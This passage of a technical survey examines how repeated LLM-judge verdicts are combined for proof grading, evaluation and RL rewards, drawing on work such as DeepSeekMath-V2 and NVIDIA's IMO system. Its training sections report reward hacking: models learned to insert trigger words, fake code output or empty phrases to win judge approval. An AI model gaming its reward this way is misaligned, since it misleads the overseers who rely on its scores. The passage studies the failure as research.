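$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}$$

A single extreme warning sign is enough to produce a high risk score. In one example, all 17 judges preferred the same response from Chatbot Arena, but people preferred the other one. The first two signs were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the third, which reflects the panel's sensitivity to the order of the responses, was 1.00. The risk score was 0.97, so the method would have sent the verdict to a person for review.

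The risk score is useful on average. In Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority verdict disagreed with people on 34.3% of all items, but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The best simpler measure of uncertainty reduced the rate to 22.2%.

Ba and colleagues also compared items with identical patterns of votes, unanimous or split, so the votes couldn't show which verdicts were wrong. For example, they compared a four-to-one vote only with other four-to-one votes in which the same four judges had backed the same candidate. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one 69.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. The risk score therefore finds some errors that vote counts can't, but it misses many others.

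The risk score did worst where shared errors are most likely. On LLMBar, whose pairs are designed to mislead judges, the panel was wrong 37% of the time. Among the items where the judges were confident on average, the risk score ranked a wrong verdict above a correct one only 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. If all the judges are confident, agree, and keep the same answer when the order or criteria change, none of the three signs will reveal a shared mistake. Finding those errors takes a correct answer from another source, such as a person or a program that can check the response.

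## Aggregated judgments in training, proof grading and evaluation practice

Developers who use AI judges to grade mathematical proofs now collect dozens of judgments per proof, and their systems have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It isn't clear how much of that success comes from repeating the judgment. In reinforcement learning, where a judge's scores train another model, no published experiment seems to compare one judgment per response with several.

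### How DeepSeekMath-V2 grades proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors). Because a judge can give the right score but report flaws that don't exist, they also trained a meta-verifier, a second judge that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model, the meta-verifier writes out its reasons.

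Shao and colleagues needed labels for new proofs to keep improving the judge, and they produced them by repeated grading:

1. The judge writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
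4. If no reported flaw holds up, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

Like DeepSeek-GRM's filter, this rule can overturn the judge's consensus. Suppose the judge detects a flaw in only 20% of its runs. A majority of eight runs would almost always accept the proof, but there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight finds the flaw. The rule also lets through more false alarms, so it depends on the meta-verifier to reject them. If the judge wrongly reports a flaw in a correct proof in 5% of its runs, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 runs raises a false alarm. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way entirely replaced human ones, and the team says they agreed well with expert judgments.

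For the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs in the first round and analyzes each one 64 times. It then rewrites the proofs with the highest mean scores, using some of the analyses as feedback. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 analyses. Human experts confirmed that the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

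These results show that the whole system works. Shao and colleagues didn't repeat the search with fewer analyses per proof, so the contribution of the repeated grading is unknown. Passing 64 checks suggests that the judge would object in fewer than about 5% of its runs, but it is weaker evidence that the proof is correct.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, tried the same kind of search with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Its grade on a set of proof problems rose from 40% to 54%, for 17 times as many tokens. On problems that only need a final answer, the search lowered its score from 66.3% to 58.3%. The judging prompt demands rigorous proofs, so the search rejected correct answers that skipped details and replaced them with more rigorous-looking ones that were sometimes wrong. Repeated grading enforced the wrong standard more consistently. (GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI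 model, gained eight points from the same procedure, so the harm depends on the model.)

### Voting rules and shared blind spots

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the voting rule more directly. NVIDIA's system officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Two versions of the company's Nemotron model, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained with reinforcement learning, each judge a proof eight times. The search accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. The team chose this strict rule because a wrong acceptance ends the search with a bad proof, while a wrong rejection only delays it.

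They tested several rules on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies as the reference:

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
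| Both versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Both plus the original model, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

No rule in the table is best on both counts. The second judge rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the fine-tuned version accepted on its own. But Moshkov and colleagues didn't test 16 judgments from the fine-tuned version alone, so some of the improvement may come from having more chances to reject a proof.

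Of the 25 proofs that the 16 judgments accepted, the jury gave 23 full marks. Of the remaining two, one had a minor formal gap and one was worthless because there is an explicit counterexample to its conclusion. All 24 judgments had given both proofs full marks, so no rule for combining them could have caught either mistake. At the competition itself, both the system's judges and the outside jury estimated a total of about 32 points. The two extra points came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot that the models share.

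In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) scaled proof judging to millions of tokens. Reinforcement learning improved their judges on proof-level measures but not in final-answer precision. The researchers concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

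There is some evidence that more judgments help a search decide which proofs to develop. Moshkov and colleagues took problems that their system had solved after at least one rewrite and traced each solution back to its first-round proof. Choosing proofs with three judgments instead of up to 64 would have discarded that first-round proof in 44% of the problems. However, the test is biased toward the larger number, because it starts from proofs already selected with up to 64 judgments and doesn't count solutions that might have come from the proofs that three judgments would have kept.

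The combining rule mattered less in this setting. The team noticed that the lowest judgment often reflected a real gap in the proof that was obscured by the mean, so they tried ranking proofs by how few zero scores they received. After ten rounds of rewriting, this rule and the mean had each led to accepted proofs for 44 of 51 problems.

### Aggregated scores as a training reward

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, lists judge aggregation as "Not tested in RL". That entry is about panels of different models, but the evidence on repeated runs of one judge is no better. Even Shao and colleagues define the reward for their proof writer as a single score from the judge. There are therefore no figures for how several judgments per response would change the trained model's quality, compute use or reward gaming.

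*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a separate training run for each judge as the strongest test, but uses a knockout tournament among eight responses instead because full runs are expensive.

The closest controlled evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, changing only how the judge reported its verdicts. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better model than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of the 8 that used the stronger judge, though many of the differences were small. But ratings made the stronger judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings where they measured accuracy.

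Ties probably explain much of this. The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as DeepSeek-GRM's training did. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt when every response to it gets the same score. Ratings produced fewer ties. Summing several judgments would also reduce ties, so it could help training even if it didn't make the judge more accurate.

But breaking ties can also add noise. Standard GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces the response:

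$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If seven of eight responses have the same mean score and the eighth has a higher one, the eighth's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, whether it leads by three points or by a tenth of a point. If the tenth of a point came from one odd judgment, training reinforces that response as strongly as a clear winner. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

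### Why training averages out noise but learns a bias

A training run already averages over many judgments. Suppose a judge scores responses with a confident opening 0.1 points too high, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. Qu and colleagues used 1,024 responses per training step. If half of them have the confident opening, the difference between the two halves' average scores has a standard error of 0.06, so the bias is hard to see in one step. Over 100 steps the standard error falls to 0.006, and the bias is 16 times that. The noise mostly cancels across steps, while the bias pushes the model in the same direction at every step. Averaging several judgments per response reduces the noise, so both the bias and real differences in quality become clear in fewer steps.

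In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems and a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Random mistakes slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Mistakes that the model could trigger did much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its success rate leveled off at 64.3%.

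Real judges can cause the same kind of failure. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi, the judge tended to accept empty phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Random noise can also do harm. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points on a math test when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards caused a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points. Repeated judging might recover some of such a loss, provided the errors vary from run to run.

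The combining rule also affects what the model learns. Here are the expected rewards from nine judgments, each of which either accepts (1) or rejects (0):

| Response and how often one run accepts it | Mean of nine | Majority of nine | All nine must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick, 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Trick, 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Correct answer, 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Averaging the judgments makes the reward for a trick vary less but doesn't change its expected value. A majority vote raises the expected reward for any trick that fools the judge more than half the time. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the reward for the weaker trick, but it also rejects most correct answers and still rewards the stronger trick.

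### Latency and compute

Judgments run in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, so they add little delay if there are enough processors, but they multiply the computation needed to generate text. With eight judgments per response, Qu and colleagues would have needed 8,192 judge runs for every training step instead of 1,024. They chose speed instead and graded with GPT-OSS-20B, because its average error of 1.19 points on a seven-point scale was close to the 1.16 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. They note that a slow grader can also hold up the rest of an asynchronous training system.

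The NVIDIA team's reinforcement learning run used 128 computing nodes for training, 128 for writing proofs and 16 for judging them. If those 16 nodes made one judgment per proof, making eight would take 128 judging nodes and increase the total from 272 to 384, or by 41%.

That money could pay for new responses instead. If real differences between responses have standard deviation σ_r, judging noise has standard deviation σ_j, and writing and judging a response cost c_w and c_j, the most precise estimate of what earns a high reward for a fixed budget comes from about

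$$k^* = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_j}}$$

judgments per response. With writing eight times as expensive as judging, as the node counts suggest, k* is 1.4 if the noise is half as large as the real differences and 2.8 if they are equal. This is a rough guide that ignores ties and bias, but it suggests that two or three judgments will often be enough in training. Grading a final proof is different, because there the developer needs the right verdict on one particular response.

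### What developers document

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a wide range of practices, and some developers repeat the judgment many times. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge reviews each proof eight times at temperature 1.0, with up to 65,536 tokens per review. Wang and colleagues draw 32 scores from their diffusion reward model by default because larger samples gave steadier estimates.

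Other papers try to avoid the noise. The judge in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) runs at a temperature of 0.1 to reduce random variation in the rewards. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, arranges 16 responses in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbors. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels position bias.

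| Where | Judgments per response | How they are combined | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, evaluation | 8 or 32 | Majority | To measure whether proofs are correct |
| Shao and colleagues, search | 64 | Mean to rank, unanimity to stop | Confidence that the proof is correct |
| Moshkov and colleagues, search | 16 from two models | Mean to rank, unanimity to stop | A wrong acceptance ends the search |
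| Moshkov and colleagues, final choice | 48 from three models | Mean | To rank the finalists |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, training | 2 comparisons | Ranking | Fewer calls, no position bias |
| Wang and colleagues, scoring | 32 | Distribution of scores | Stability |

The outside jury in Moshkov and colleagues' experiments scores proofs more strictly than a mean would. If the three models' scores are within two points of each other, the lowest is the final score. Otherwise, each model reads the others' assessments and grades the proof again, and the lowest new score is final.

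### Choosing among more and more answers

A biased judge can also do harm outside training, when it picks the best of many answers. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) study how the result depends on k, the number of candidate answers rather than judgments. They use a simple mathematical model in which answers are numbers and the judge prefers those closest to its own target. More answers always help if the target is close to the truth, but if it is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises as k grows.

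For example, suppose the truth is 10, a model's answers are spread around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks the answer closest to 11.5:

| Candidate answers | Mean squared error of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 |

At first the judge's bias helps by pulling the choice up from 8 toward 10. With enough candidates, though, the judge can find an answer near 11.5, the value it prefers. Judging each answer several times wouldn't change that preference. With 1,000 candidates, it could even make the result worse, because a slightly noisy judge would sometimes choose an answer closer to 10. Halder and Pehlevan similarly find that some randomness in the selection can reduce the error when the judge is misaligned.

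Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school math problems and the general-purpose Mistral-7B judged the answers. Accuracy was best at a limited number of candidates, which they describe as qualitative support for the theory. With a reward model trained to check each step of a solution, the error fell slowly but almost steadily as the number of candidates grew. They report an exponent of 0.187 for the Llama model, so each doubling of the candidates cuts the error by about 12%.
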